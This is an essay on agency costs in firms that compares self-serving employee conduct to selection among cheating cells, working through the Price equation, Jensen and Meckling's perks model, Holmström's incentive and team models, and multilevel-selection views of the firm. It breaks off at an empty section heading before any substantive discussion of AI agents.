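# Employee self-interest as selection within the firm, and what a staff of AI agents would change

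## Firms, organisms and selection at two levels

A firm depends on people whose interests differ from its own, which costs it money. Economists measure that cost and study the contracts that reduce it. Some evolutionary thinkers see the conflict as selection at a lower level working against selection at a higher one, as cancer cells work against a body. Others think incentives alone explain it, or doubt that firms evolve in a sense strong enough for the comparison. The dispute has recently become practical because firms now give work to AI agents, software that carries out tasks on its own and may have no salary, career or leisure to protect.

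*Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) uses five years of internal accounts from a multinational conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and twenty business units. Eight times in those years, headquarters sold shares it held in unrelated companies, which left it with spare cash averaging about two and a half times the group's annual capital investment. None of the units had planned on the money. Investment rose across the units, but the heads who scored high on power and connections (a long career in the firm, for example, or a wide network at work) raised theirs about 40% more than their peers did, even after adjusting for each unit's prospects. The 2013 journal version adds that the powerful managers overinvested and their units later performed worse.

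When the head of a unit wins a larger budget and the company would have done better to spend the money elsewhere, the unit resembles a cell whose multiplication harms the body. In both cases a part grows and the whole is worse off. How much further the resemblance goes depends on what selection is and whether it occurs inside the company.

The economists' vocabulary does not depend on selection. A principal is a person or body for whom someone else acts: shareholders are the principal of a chief executive, and headquarters is the principal of a unit head. Employees are all the humans who work for the firm, including the chief executive. A private interest is something an employee wants for themselves, such as leisure, pay, status or keeping the job, that can conflict with the firm's interest. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) introduced the concept of agency cost, which is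 what a principal loses because someone else acts for it: spending on monitoring, spending on assurances, and the value still lost despite both. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) traces all of Jensen's work to the idea that people pursue their own objectives and that organisations bear the cost when those objectives conflict. The conglomerate's misplaced investment is an agency cost in this sense, and would be one even if no firm ever failed and no employee was ever promoted.

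### What a cheating cell gains

Natural selection occurs when things vary, their offspring inherit the variation, and the variation affects how well they survive or reproduce. *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression* (Laplane, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2025) finds that cells, mitochondria, whole organisms and ant colonies all meet these conditions. Biologists call selection at more than one level at once multilevel selection, and the levels can favour opposite traits.

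Cancer is the standard example. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) lists five services that cells perform for the body: they hold back from dividing, die when they should, keep to a specialised job, share resources and maintain their surroundings. A cell with a mutation that stops it performing one of these services may leave more descendants than its neighbours, because it divides when they do not, survives damage that should have killed it, or draws new blood vessels towards itself. Its daughter cells inherit the mutation and outgrow their neighbours in turn. The mutant cells gain only a larger share of the next generation of cells, while the body loses working tissue and often dies.

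Aktipis and colleagues call this cheating, by which they mean only that a shared rule breaks down in a way that gives the cheater an advantage. They do not suppose that the cell has a strategy. They describe five kinds of cheating, and the unit head with the outsized budget comes closest to the cell that takes more than its share of resources.

Selection has acted on bodies too. An animal that dies of a tumour before it breeds leaves no young, so animals with better defences, such as checks on cell division, left more. Many tumour suppressor genes date from when multicellular life began. Laplane and colleagues argue that cancer mostly strikes after people have had their children partly because selection has already removed those who got it early, so its late onset doesn't show that it hardly matters to selection. In the United States between 2017 and 2019, 5.9% of women and 3.5% of men still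 developed cancer before the age of 50.

Cancer is an imperfect model for firms, though. Cancer cells do not normally pass into the next generation of bodies, so the effects of selection among them are lost when the patient dies, and Laplane and colleagues conclude that cancer is not multilevel selection in the full sense. They make an exception for transmissible cancers, such as the facial tumour whose cells pass from one Tasmanian devil to another. They also describe a case that may suit firms better, the Japanese ant *Pristomyrmex punctatus*. This species has no queens. Its workers lay eggs while young and do the colony's chores later, but a lineage of large workers living among them lays eggs and does little else.

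A firm is arguably more like that ants' nest than like a body. An ordinary tumour dies with the body it grows in, but a manager whose habits helped to ruin one company can take them to the next, and so can the colleagues who learned from him.

### The Price partition

George Price had been a chemist on the Manhattan Project and a science journalist before he turned to evolutionary theory, where he found a way to put both levels of selection into one equation. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in a form that comes to this:

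$$\Delta_S \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}_j(W_j, Z_j) + \mathrm{E}_j\big[\mathrm{Cov}_k(w_{jk}, z_{jk})\big]$$

The total change that selection makes in the average of a trait equals the covariance of group fitness with the group's average trait, plus the average within-group covariance of individual fitness with the trait. Here $z_{jk}$ is the trait of individual $k$ in group $j$, and $w_{jk}$ is that individual's fitness, meaning its contribution to the next generation, scaled so that the average is one. $Z_j$ and $W_j$ are the averages of $z_{jk}$ and $w_{jk}$ within group $j$. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero when they have no linear association or one of them does not vary.

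An invented example shows how the terms can diverge. Let $z$ be 1 for a manager who pads budgets, asking for more than the unit needs, and 0 for one who does not. A manager's fitness is the number of managers in the next period who owe their budgeting habits to him, because he stays on, promotes people like himself or is imitated. Two firms have 100 managers each.

| | Padders before | Padders after | Others before | Others after | Padders' share |
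|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 20 | 32 | 80 | 96 | 20% → 25% |
| Firm B | 80 | 64 | 20 | 8 | 80% → 89% |
| Both | 100 | 96 | 100 | 104 | 50% → 48% |

Padders do better than their colleagues inside each firm, and their share rises in both. Their share across the two firms combined falls from 50% to 48%, because the firm with more padders shrinks from 100 managers to 72 while the other grows to 128. The between-firm term is −0.084 and the within-firm term is +0.064, which add up to the overall change of −0.020. If the two firms had fared more alike, the overall share of padders would have risen. Gardner sees no reason to expect in advance that either term will dominate.

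The within-group term depends on differences among a firm's employees. If all of them pad, or none do, the covariance inside that firm is zero. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* makes the general point that the more alike the members of a group are, the less room there is for selection within it and the more for selection between groups.

The partition also omits the transmission term in Price's full equation, which covers every change that does not come from some individuals contributing more than others. If a new bonus scheme turns every manager into a padder overnight, all of that change counts as transmission. Anyone who thinks self-serving conduct is simply a response to incentives can express that view as a claim that transmission accounts for all of the change.

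The equation is an identity, true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict how fast padding will spread. Gardner reports that Van Veelen and colleagues likened it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know precisely that. This seems fair as far as it goes. The equation defines "selection" for anything that can grow or shrink in relative numbers, whether or not genes are involved.

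Splitting selection into between-firm and within-firm terms is weaker at identifying causes. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026), a review of 94 studies, warns that the two terms do not by themselves reveal the level at which selection acts. Suppose Firm A grew only because its honest managers also happened to be able people who would have done well anywhere. The between-firm term would be the same as if something about the firm itself had caused the growth.

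### Cooperation and conflict as scales

In *Problems of multi-species organisms*, the biologists David Queller and Joan Strassmann define an organism as a unit whose subunits have all evolved to be highly cooperative, with very little conflict. They treat this as a matter of degree, so a thing is more like an organism when it combines more cooperation with less conflict. Cooperation and conflict are separate scales, and strangers in a waiting room have almost none of either. The conglomerate is highly cooperative, since it could not otherwise run plants in more than fifteen countries, but it also has a fair amount of conflict. *The social organism*, a related paper, allows that some conflict may remain even in a true organism.

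Many of the traits that people associate with organisms are inessential on this view. *Beyond society* (2009) includes physical contiguity, close relatedness and development from a single cell among them. A firm has none of these three traits, but that does not rule it out as an organism.

The scores can also change over time. In *Contextual organismality*, Díaz-Muñoz, Boddy and colleagues (2016) cite the honey bee colony, a textbook case of harmony that begins with rival queens fighting to the death. Social amoebae hunt alone while food is plentiful and join into a single crawling slug when they starve. Perhaps the conglomerate, too, is more unified in a lean quarter than in one when cash comes in.

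Other definitions would give other answers. Okasha, in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, requires adaptations, functional organisation and some autonomy. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, judges whole societies by their size, how specialised their members are and whether members could survive apart from them, and proposes that human society is becoming a higher-level individual. A multinational does well on size and specialisation but badly on inseparability, because employees can resign and find work elsewhere. Queller and Strassmann's scales fit the present question better because it concerns conflict inside the firm. However, their definition requires that the parts *evolved* to cooperate, and whether anything about firms evolved is disputed. That requirement has to be dropped here, so "organism-like" can only describe how the parts of a firm behave now.

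### Three claims that need separating

Comparing a firm to a body and its managers to tumours combines three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The claims are that employees' interests conflict with the firm's, that selection inside firms favours self-serving conduct (conduct that benefits an employee or a unit at the firm's expense), and that market selection has adapted firms.

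Interests can conflict without selection. Over-budgeting was general practice in the conglomerate, where units invested less than their approved budgets nearly 85% of the time. If all managers pad their budgets equally because it benefits them, the firm bears the cost, but there is no variation for selection to act on. The windfalls were divided unequally, which does show variation, but this is still evidence of conflicting interests rather than selection. To show selection, one would need to know whether the powerful unit heads were promoted faster, stayed longer or were imitated more than the rest.

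Selection can also favour self-serving conduct when nobody is pursuing a private interest. A unit head may sincerely believe that his unit deserves more money and seek nothing for himself. If headquarters promotes the heads of growing units, and younger managers copy those who are promoted, the habit of seeking more money for one's unit still spreads at the firm's expense. Cancer is the pure case, since cells have no motives.

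Fama and Jensen (1983) relied on market selection and took conflicts of interest as given. They asked why organisations survive when the people who make decisions do not bear the financial risk, and found part of the answer in contracts that have some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. Their argument does not require self-serving conduct to be spreading inside the firm. Market selection does not require a conflict of interest either. A better warehouse layout could spread because the firms that had it outgrew the rest, even if every employee were devoted to the company. The market may also close down firms every day without making the survivors better adapted, if the survivors' strengths do not last.

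Claims about selection within firms and selection among firms can be logically independent and still bear on one another. In *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, Gardner (2015) distinguishes the modest claim that selection acts among groups from the strong claim that groups are adapted. He argues that groups will look designed for their own success only where something, such as clonality or the repression of competition, has almost eliminated selection within them. If this carries over to firms, anyone who believes that self-serving conduct is spreading vigorously inside them has less reason to believe that the market has made them well designed as wholes.

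## The view that agency costs are a matter of incentives

Before Bengt Holmström became an economist, he was a planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate with twenty or thirty factories. His job was to collect figures for a large computer model meant to help headquarters decide where to invest. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016), he recalls that the factory staff distrusted him and wanted to know which numbers to give him to get their plants the money they needed. The data arrived slowly, he came to doubt them, and after some months he advised the company to give up on the model.

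Most economists would see no need for a theory of selection here. The factory staff could see what the figures were for and acted accordingly. They need not have outlasted more honest colleagues or picked up the habit from a successful boss. On this view, agency costs arise because people have different interests and foresee the consequences of their actions. The people they deal with also look ahead, so they adjust the price, write a contract or pay somebody to check.

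### The owner who sells shares

Jensen and Meckling begin with someone who owns all of a firm and runs it. He enjoys perks at the firm's expense, such as a thicker carpet, a bigger computer than the work requires, or supplies bought from friends. As sole owner, he pays for every dollar of these perks himself. Once he has sold 5% of the shares, a dollar of perks costs him only 95 cents, and that cost falls further as he sells more.

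An invented example shows who pays for the perks. Suppose a firm would be worth $10 million if its owner took no perks, and perks costing $F$ million are worth $2\sqrt{0.1F}$ million to him, so each extra dollar of perks is worth less to him than the last. As sole owner, he stops at $100,000, where one more dollar of perks is worth exactly a dollar to him. If he sells half the shares, he stops at $400,000, where one more dollar of perks is worth 50 cents to him.

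| In thousands of dollars | Sole owner | Half sold, no audit | Half sold, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on perks | 100 | 400 | 225 |
| Cost of audit | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Value of the firm | 9,900 | 9,600 | 9,750 |
| Worth of the perks to him | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| His wealth plus perks | 10,100 | 10,000 | 10,050 |

Buyers who expect him to behave like this will pay $4.8 million for half the firm rather than $4.95 million. His remaining half is also worth $4.8 million. His wealth therefore falls by the full $300,000 that the firm loses in value, although he owns only half the shares. The extra perks are worth $200,000 to him, so he is $100,000 worse off. Jensen and Meckling prove that, in general, the seller bears the entire loss as long as buyers guess his future conduct correctly on average.

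He therefore has a reason to want limits on his perks. In the last column, a $25,000 audit holds them to $225,000 and leaves him $50,000 better off. If the shareholders pay the auditor, the fee counts as monitoring. If he pays the auditor himself to reassure them, it counts as bonding, Jensen and Meckling's term for spending on assurances. He bears the cost either way, because shareholders who expect to pay for the audit pay less for their shares. The agency cost is now $150,000, which is the $25,000 fee plus a residual loss of $125,000, the amount he still spends on perks beyond what a sole owner would.

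He will sell only if he has a use for the cash that is worth more to him than this loss. That is why Jensen and Meckling refuse to call the loss waste. They compare calling agency costs inefficient because they are above zero to complaining that iron ore isn't free. To show waste, an economist would have to find a workable arrangement that costs less. Agency costs differ from cancer in this respect, because the owner and his buyers both prefer the deal even with the residual loss, while a tumour gives the body nothing in return.

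The result depends on the buyers' foresight, because if they underestimate the manager's taste for perks, they bear part of the loss. The model has only one manager, who makes one decision, while shareholders in a real company may have bought years before the conduct that hurts them. Jensen and Meckling suspect that a bigger problem than perks is that a manager with a smaller stake may stop looking for profitable new ventures, because finding and running them is hard work.

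### Paying for effort

Shirking is the main worry with employees who own no shares. The usual remedy is a bonus, and the standard model shows why even the best bonus leaves some of the loss in place. Let an employee's output be $y = e + \varepsilon$, where $e$ is her effort and $\varepsilon$ is luck, with an average of zero and variance $v$. The firm sees $y$ but not $e$. It pays her a salary $s$ plus a share $b$ of output. Effort costs her $ce^2/2$, so each further hour is more of a burden, and $r$ measures how much she dislikes risk. With normally distributed luck and a particular (exponential) form of utility, Gibbons (1996), in *Incentives and Careers in Organizations*, shows that the job is worth as much to her as a certain payment of

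$$s + be - \frac{ce^2}{2} - \frac{rb^2v}{2}$$

The last term is what the risk in her pay costs her. She picks the effort that makes this sum largest, which is $e = b/c$. The firm expects a profit of $(1-b)e - s$. When the two are added the salary cancels out, and the total surplus is

$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{rb^2v}{2}$$

This is largest when

$$b^* = \frac{1}{1 + rcv}$$

Take $r = 2$, $c = 1$ and $v = 0.5$. The best share is 0.5, and she puts in an effort of 0.5. If the firm could see effort and pay for it directly, she would put in 1 and the surplus would be 0.5. Under the best bonus, the surplus is 0.25. Half of the shortfall comes from work she doesn't do and half from the risk she carries. Giving her the full value of her output ($b = 1$) would raise effort to 1, but the risk would use up the entire surplus, and the two sides would be no better off than with a fixed salary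 and no effort.

The salary determines how the employer and the employee divide the surplus. She will not take the job unless it is at least as good as her alternatives, so, as Holmström points out, the employer ultimately bears the cost of her effort and her risk. Jensen and Meckling's owner bears the cost for a similar reason, since investors can also refuse to buy his shares.

In this model, a conflict of interest causes no loss by itself. The loss comes from trying to motivate a cautious employee with a noisy measure of her effort. She would always rather work less, but if she doesn't mind risk ($r = 0$), or if output measures effort exactly ($v = 0$), the best share is 1 and nothing is lost. She then in effect rents the job from the firm and keeps whatever she produces.

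Bonuses change how hard people work, but Gibbons thinks the model fails to explain why they cause firms so much trouble. Sears abolished commissions in its car repair shops in 1992, after mechanics misled customers into paying for repairs they did not need. Luck and risk have little to do with such cases. In later models by Holmström, Paul Milgrom and George Baker, the employee has more than one way to raise the figure her bonus depends on.

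Suppose the employee can do useful work $e_1$ or pad the figures by $e_2$, the firm can measure only the sum of the two, and each costs her half its square. A bonus share of $b$ then leads her to choose $e_1 = e_2 = b$. The surplus is $b - b^2$, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $b = 0.5$. Useful work alone would give 0.5. These figures happen to match the earlier ones, although here she is not averse to risk and the measurement contains no luck.

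Holmström's example is the bank Wells Fargo, where some managers under pressure to meet sales goals opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts earned about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. He concludes that strong financial incentives inside a firm can do a lot of damage, and that it is often better to offer fixed pay and control the work through job design and rules. Most employees are on fixed pay. A firm may pay no bonuses because it has found that tying pay to the available measures would make its employees' conduct worse, rather than because it has lost control of them.

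### Free riding in teams

A firm can often measure only what a group produced together. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) studied teams that divide their output among their own members. If ten partners have the same cost of effort as before ($c = 1$) and their output is the sum of their efforts, with no luck involved, the total surplus is highest, at 5, when each puts in an effort of 1. If they share the output equally, each keeps only a tenth of what he adds, so he puts in 0.1 and the total surplus falls to 0.95.

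No way of dividing the output among the partners will restore the ideal level of effort. Border (2004) explains why in *Moral hazard in teams*, lecture notes that fill gaps in Holmström's proof. Suppose output comes in a dollar short. Nobody can tell who slacked, so everyone's pay has to fall. Near the ideal level of effort, a partner who cuts output by a dollar saves himself about a dollar's worth of trouble, so each partner must lose at least that much to be deterred. Ten partners must therefore lose ten dollars between them. But if they always split the whole output, their total pay falls by only the one dollar that is missing.

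An outsider can solve the problem by keeping whatever the partners aren't paid. Suppose each partner receives 0.6 if output reaches 10, leaving 4 for the outsider, and nothing if it falls short. Effort of 1 costs each partner 0.5, so each comes out 0.1 ahead by working as long as the others do their part. The scheme can still fail, because if everyone else is idle, a partner can't reach the target alone and is better off idle too. Holmström concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workforce have an advantage over partnerships, so the separation that costs the owner money in Jensen and Meckling's account also has a benefit.

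Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy does not generally produce the ideal effort when people dislike risk. He found that, among schemes that pay out everything, a "massacre" contract works most widely. It punishes all but one member of the team when output is low, so few partnerships seem likely to sign it.

Free riding is probably the clearest case of a large agency cost without selection. The ten identical partners lose four-fifths of the surplus, and none of them does better than the others.

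### Cash and the taste for size

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers also have reasons to expand a firm past its best size, which is known as empire building. Growth puts more resources under their control, and their pay tends to rise with sales. Firms also reward middle managers more with promotions than with annual bonuses, and a firm that isn't growing has few posts to promote them into.

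The temptation is greatest when a firm has free cash flow, which is the cash left over once it has funded every project worth more than it costs. Suppose a firm has $100 million of it, and its shareholders could earn 10% elsewhere at similar risk. The best project left returns 6% a year forever. To shareholders who could earn 10%, $6 million a year is worth $60 million, so the project loses them $40 million. The chief executive owns 1% of the shares, so his part of the loss is $400,000. If running a larger company is worth $1 million to him in pay and standing, he will go ahead. He would lose more than he gained only if he owned more than 2.5% of the shares.

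Both sides in the example know the return, but the shareholders want the cash and the chief executive wants to keep it. He could promise them higher dividends, but he could cut those later. Jensen's solution was debt. If the firm borrows $1 billion at 10% and uses the money to buy back its own shares, it must pay $100 million in interest every year, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it doesn't. Debt on this scale is a form of bonding. It also brings a risk of bankruptcy, and Jensen thought it less useful for fast-growing firms that have good projects and little spare cash.

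Jensen's main evidence came from the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the companies with too much capacity but plenty of cash. The ten largest had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They continued to explore, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar spent brought in reserves worth from less than 60 cents to 90 cents. They also bought businesses they did not understand. Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon an office equipment maker. Jensen allows that these purchases did poorly partly because of bad luck.

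The oil case fits the incentives view quite well. Oil executives presumably liked running big companies before 1973 too, but after that they had more cash within their reach, and their spending became wasteful without a new kind of manager taking over. Similarly, the windfalls at the conglomerate in *Opening the Black Box* went to unit heads who were already in their posts.

Shleifer and Vishny, in *Management entrenchment*, add that growth can make a chief executive harder to replace. If he expands the firm in directions that suit his own talents, his advantage over any successor applies to a larger business. The shareholders then lose more by dismissing him, so he can demand more latitude, though this strategy takes considerable foresight.

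### Working for the next employer

An employee may work hard with no bonus at all because she wants other employers to think well of her. The economist Eugene Fama suggested in 1980 that such career concerns might make incentive contracts unnecessary for managers. Holmström tested the idea in a model that he first published in 1982 and again as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). An employee's output in year $t$ is

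$$y_t = \eta + e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\eta$ is her talent, $e_t$ her effort and $\varepsilon_t$ luck. Nobody knows her talent at the start, including her. Employers compete for her, so each year she earns what they expect her to produce, and they revise their opinion as her record grows.

How far they revise their opinion of her talent depends on how much they already know. If they are as uncertain about her talent at the start as they are about one year's luck (equal variances), they give her first year's output a weight of 1/2 and their earlier opinion the same. The second year's output gets a weight of 1/3, the third year's 1/4, and by the tenth year the weight is only 1/11.

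Employers can work out how hard an employee in a given situation will try, and they subtract the effect of that effort before judging her talent. She still has to make the effort, because if she slacked, they would mistake the poor result for a lack of ability.

Suppose her career lasts four years and she values future pay as highly as present pay. An extra unit of output in the first year raises her pay by 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1/4 in the fourth, about 1.08 in all. An extra unit in the second year raises her later pay by 0.58 in total, one in the third year by 0.25, and one in the last year by nothing. If effort again costs her half its square, her effort each year equals that year's figure, while the ideal is 1 every year. She slightly overworks at first and then does less and less. Holmström found this pattern, and it is why career concerns cannot replace contracts as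 Fama had hoped. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some of the mathematics without changing the qualitative results.

In this example, the firm gets a good deal of work from her early on without paying a bonus for it. Gibbons and Kevin Murphy inferred that bonuses should grow as a manager approaches retirement, to replace the fading motive, and the pay of American chief executives seems to fit this pattern.

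An employee's career interests can also conflict with the firm's. In Holmström's account, the employee cares about the return to her reputation and the firm about its financial return, and the two may have little to do with each other. A manager might have to choose between repairing a warehouse and launching a product that the whole industry will notice. The repair may be worth twice as much to the firm, but no other employer will hear of it. Whether her ambition helps or harms the firm depends on how closely the work outsiders can see matches the work the firm needs.

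### What an employee can do and a cell cannot

All the models above rely on abilities that cells lack. A mutation that makes a cell divide faster spreads because of what it has already done for that cell's descendants, whereas employees can act on what they expect to happen. Gibbons describes factories where workers on piece rates held back their output because they expected the firm to cut the rate once it saw how fast the job could be done. They were usually right. Employers swore never to cut a rate, but in the case studies he cites, all of them did.

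Employees and owners can also bargain, whereas a cell cannot agree to closer policing in return for a better blood supply. In Jensen and Meckling's account, the owner accepts an audit because it raises the price of his shares. New terms can immediately change how the same people behave, so the two views differ in practice. If managers pad their budgets because the rules reward padding, replacing the managers will achieve nothing, since the newcomers will face the same rules.

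Finally, employees can quit, and contracts reflect this. When cotton prices were high at harvest time in the American South, farmers bid against one another for labour. Hands on wages had no reason to turn down a better offer, but those due a share of the crop would lose it if they left. Gibbons reports that farmers near towns, who could easily find replacements, relied more on wages. The threat of quitting also restrains employers. Suppose a firm promises an employee a $10,000 bonus that no court could enforce, and she will leave if she doesn't get it. At an interest rate of 10%, the firm does better to pay the bonus as long as it expects her to bring in at least $1,000 of profit a year.

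Jensen and Meckling have a more basic objection to treating a firm as a body. They describe it as a legal fiction that ties together contracts among owners, employees, lenders, suppliers and customers. They compare its behaviour to that of the wheat market, which results from many people's conflicting aims and which nobody thinks of as having aims of its own. They even doubt that it makes sense to separate what is inside a firm from what is outside. If they are right, self-serving conduct harms the people who made those contracts, and there is no separate entity for it to harm.

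This is a strong case that agency costs can arise without selection, but a weaker one that selection is absent. The models assume a degree of foresight that people often lack. At Ahlstrom, Holmström tried to make the factories pay a market-like price for investment funds, and he says he made all the mistakes a beginner is likely to make. If even the designers of contracts learn by trial and error, which contracts survive may depend partly on which firms survive. Fama and Jensen do not dispute this, and they credit the economist Armen Alchian with an early use of natural selection in economics.

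Within the firm, promotion is an awkward case for the incentive view. In Jensen's account, promotion is a reward, and middle managers want the firm to grow because they can see that growth will create posts for them. This account doesn't require selection, but filling the posts selects some managers over others, and those promoted will choose whom to promote next.

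## The view that self-serving conduct is selection inside the firm

Suppose two unit heads are competing for a seat on the executive board. Every year, one has asked for more money than his unit needed, and the unit has grown by half. The other asked for what she needed, and her unit is the same size as before. The board promotes him because he has run a bigger unit. Even if nobody in the firm behaves differently as a result, a larger share of its senior managers now pad their budgets.

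Some evolutionary thinkers believe that much of the self-serving conduct in firms becomes common through selection, because it helps people get ahead of their colleagues, whether or not they planned it. In their view, competition between firms works against this conduct by removing firms that have too much of it.

### Getting ahead of colleagues

The biologist David Sloan Wilson has argued for multilevel selection since the 1970s and has presented the theory to business audiences. ProSocial World's *The Business World Needs Multilevel Selection (MLS) Theory* (2018), an article from an organisation he co-founded, bases its case on three principles. Evolution depends on how well one does relative to others nearby, not in absolute terms. The social conduct that gives someone the greatest advantage over others in a group tends to harm the group. Conduct that is good for the group may lose out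 within it but can still win when groups compete.

The article illustrates this with the board game Monopoly. In the ordinary game, a player wins by bankrupting everyone else. In a tournament where the trophy goes to the team that develops its properties fastest, nearly every decision would be different. For example, refusing to sell a street that a neighbour needs to complete a set is good play in the ordinary game but bad play in the tournament.

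Wilson applies this to every tier of a corporation. The same conduct can benefit an employee but harm her unit, benefit the unit but harm other units, or benefit the corporation but harm the economy. An essay on the blog Mike Norman Economics calls the practices that spread through lower-level selection "often cancerous" for the unit above, and adds that selection acting only on whole firms would often be cancerous for the economy. On this view, economists who expect competition to replace bad firms with good ones make a mistake that biologists call naïve group selection, because they forget that selection also acts inside firms.

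ProSocial World considers the three principles too elementary to be wrong. That seems fair for the principle about relative success, but the claim that getting ahead tends to harm the group has many exceptions. A saleswoman may overtake her colleagues by finding new customers, which also helps the firm. In the Price partition, the within-firm term for helpful conduct can be positive, and its sign depends largely on what the firm promotes people for.

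Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013), in *Darwin's Invisible Hand*, use the theory to criticise a popular defence of free markets. The defence holds that people are selfish, that their selfishness benefits everyone, and that the fittest firms survive competition much as the fittest animals survive natural selection. But firms are groups, and if selection acted mainly on groups, it would favour members who put the group first, so people would not be selfish. Johnson and his co-authors resolve this paradox by supposing that selection acted on both individuals and groups. On their account, it left humans with traits, such as a wish for prestige and a dislike of free riders, that often lead them to serve a group while pursuing their own ends. In a summary for ProSocial World (2013), they advise firms to work with these traits instead of settling for a compromise between the individual and the group.

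An economist could deny that there is a paradox. Competition might favour firms whose contracts get good work out of selfish people, in which case nobody has to become selfless. Also, the selection that shaped these traits mostly happened before firms existed. It may explain what employees are like when they join, but not which habits will spread among them afterwards.

### The firm as an environment for its employees

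Stoelhorst (2008), in *Universal Darwinism from the bottom up*, describes in more detail what happens after that first day. Evolutionary economists since Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had mostly described a firm by its routines, which the market preserves or eliminates. Stoelhorst objects that only employees act, and that anything new in a firm's behaviour starts with one of them, such as a new chief executive or an inventive engineer. These people compete for money and status, and the firm is the environment they compete in.

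He names four sources of selection on their conduct, and real firms combine all four. Markets act through prices, colleagues through peer pressure, superiors through their power to enforce, and experts through rules, including the criteria for promotion.

The hierarchy matters as well as the market because a superior may reward conduct that customers would punish. Suppose an engineer hides a fault to meet a launch date, and his boss, who sees only that he met the date, promotes him. When customers discover the fault two years later, he is running the department and has taught its new engineers what counts as success. The market penalises the whole firm for the fault but does not reverse his promotion.

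Stoelhorst therefore sees a firm's internal organisation both as the environment employees must adapt to and as the firm's means of retaining the conduct that helps it compete. The conduct that employees adopt to suit that environment will not necessarily help the firm. Stoelhorst draws here on the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1994 that selection among individuals and among small face-to-face groups undermines selection among firms.

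Stoelhorst's later draft, *An Evolutionary Theory of the Firm*, extends the theory to agency costs. Economists have separate theories for managers who neglect their shareholders, for team members who shirk, and for hold-up, in which one party exploits another that has made an investment of little use elsewhere. Stoelhorst treats all of these as one problem, which is that groups of cooperators beat other groups, but selfish members beat the cooperators in their own group. He thinks people can overcome it because they evolved moral sentiments and because norms and laws reinforce those sentiments. By moral sentiments he means all the motives that lead people away from their material self-interest.

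Stoelhorst also disagrees with Jensen and Meckling, who call the firm a legal fiction. He argues that its legal status makes it a real competitor, because the law lets it own assets and continue largely independently of the individuals in it. Competition can therefore take place between firms as well as between people.

This is a useful way to group the economists' problems, but it doesn't show that selection causes them. Holmström's ten partners face the tension Stoelhorst describes, but because they are identical, no kind of conduct becomes more common among them. The tension leads to selection only where employees differ and the selfish ones become more common.

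### How conduct is passed on

On this view, the trait that varies is a way of behaving, such as padding a budget, taking credit for a colleague's work or leaving dull repairs to somebody else. Even without a genetic basis, the behavior spreads inside a firm if the people who do it get promoted more than their colleagues, stay longer, hire people like themselves or attract more imitators.

Promotion puts self-serving conduct where it has more effect. A manager who pads his budget and becomes head of a division can pad the whole division's budget, and more people can see how he got there. Retention can change a firm even when no one is promoted. If the managers who object to padded budgets get tired of arguing and resign, the share of managers who pad goes up, even though none of them has changed his behavior. Hiring extends the conduct to newcomers. A manager who believes that hard bargaining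 got him where he is will probably look for hard bargainers, and he may honestly think he is looking for talent.

Unlike the other channels, imitation doesn't require anyone to be replaced. Van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009) point out in *A group selection perspective on economic behavior, institutions and organizations* that a gene can become more common only if its carriers replace others, whereas people can pick up a habit from their peers. A trick for getting budgets approved could spread through a firm in a week.

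This view draws on a list of biases in copying from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution. People may copy a habit because it looks good in itself, because a successful person has it, or because most people do. Judging the habit itself works better but takes more time and effort than copying someone successful. A trainee who copies a division head, for example, can't tell which of his habits made him successful, so she may adopt his inflated requests along with his careful preparation.

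Copying the majority protects an honest department from a single padder, but it also makes a department full of padders hard to reform. In both cases, colleagues become more alike while firms remain different, which weakens selection inside firms.

Imitation counts as selection when some employees' conduct is copied more than others'. If employees change their conduct overnight in response to a new bonus scheme, that change belongs to the transmission term of Price's full equation rather than to selection. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because people often learn what the rules reward by seeing a colleague succeed.

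Van den Bergh and Gowdy add that in most models of group selection everyone does similar things, while firms depend on people doing different jobs. A welder has little reason to copy an accountant, so imitation is probably limited to people in comparable jobs, such as unit heads who all submit budgets to the same headquarters.

### Counterparts among cheating cells

An employee who shirks most resembles a cell that stops doing its specialised job. The cell can put its resources into dividing, which produces more cells like it, but the shirker gains free time, which doesn't produce more shirkers. Shirking will spread only if the firm keeps idle employees as readily as busy ones, or if colleagues see what shirkers get away with and join in.

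Empire building is a closer match for a cell that divides without restraint. In both cases the part's gain is its own growth, and a bigger unit has more posts, which its head can often fill. But a cancer cell's daughters inherit its mutations, while an empire builder's recruits may be frugal. Nobody knows the right size for a sales department either, whereas a liver has a fairly definite one, so it can be hard to say, even years later, whether the department's head was building an empire or seizing an opportunity.

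A manager who launches a conspicuous product to advance his career while letting the warehouse decay resembles a cell that fails to maintain its surroundings. Because he expects his reward from another employer, he also has something in common with the tumour that spreads between Tasmanian devils. But his next employer wants him and is willing to pay him, whereas a devil doesn't choose to catch the tumour. Holmström's model of careers also showed that the hope of a better job may make him work harder for his present firm, while a tumour provides no such benefit to its host.

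Harm to the whole is easy to find in all these cases. Proponents of the view must also show that self-serving conduct reproduces within firms, because employees don't pass on their conduct automatically as cells do when they divide.

### Four firms in one market

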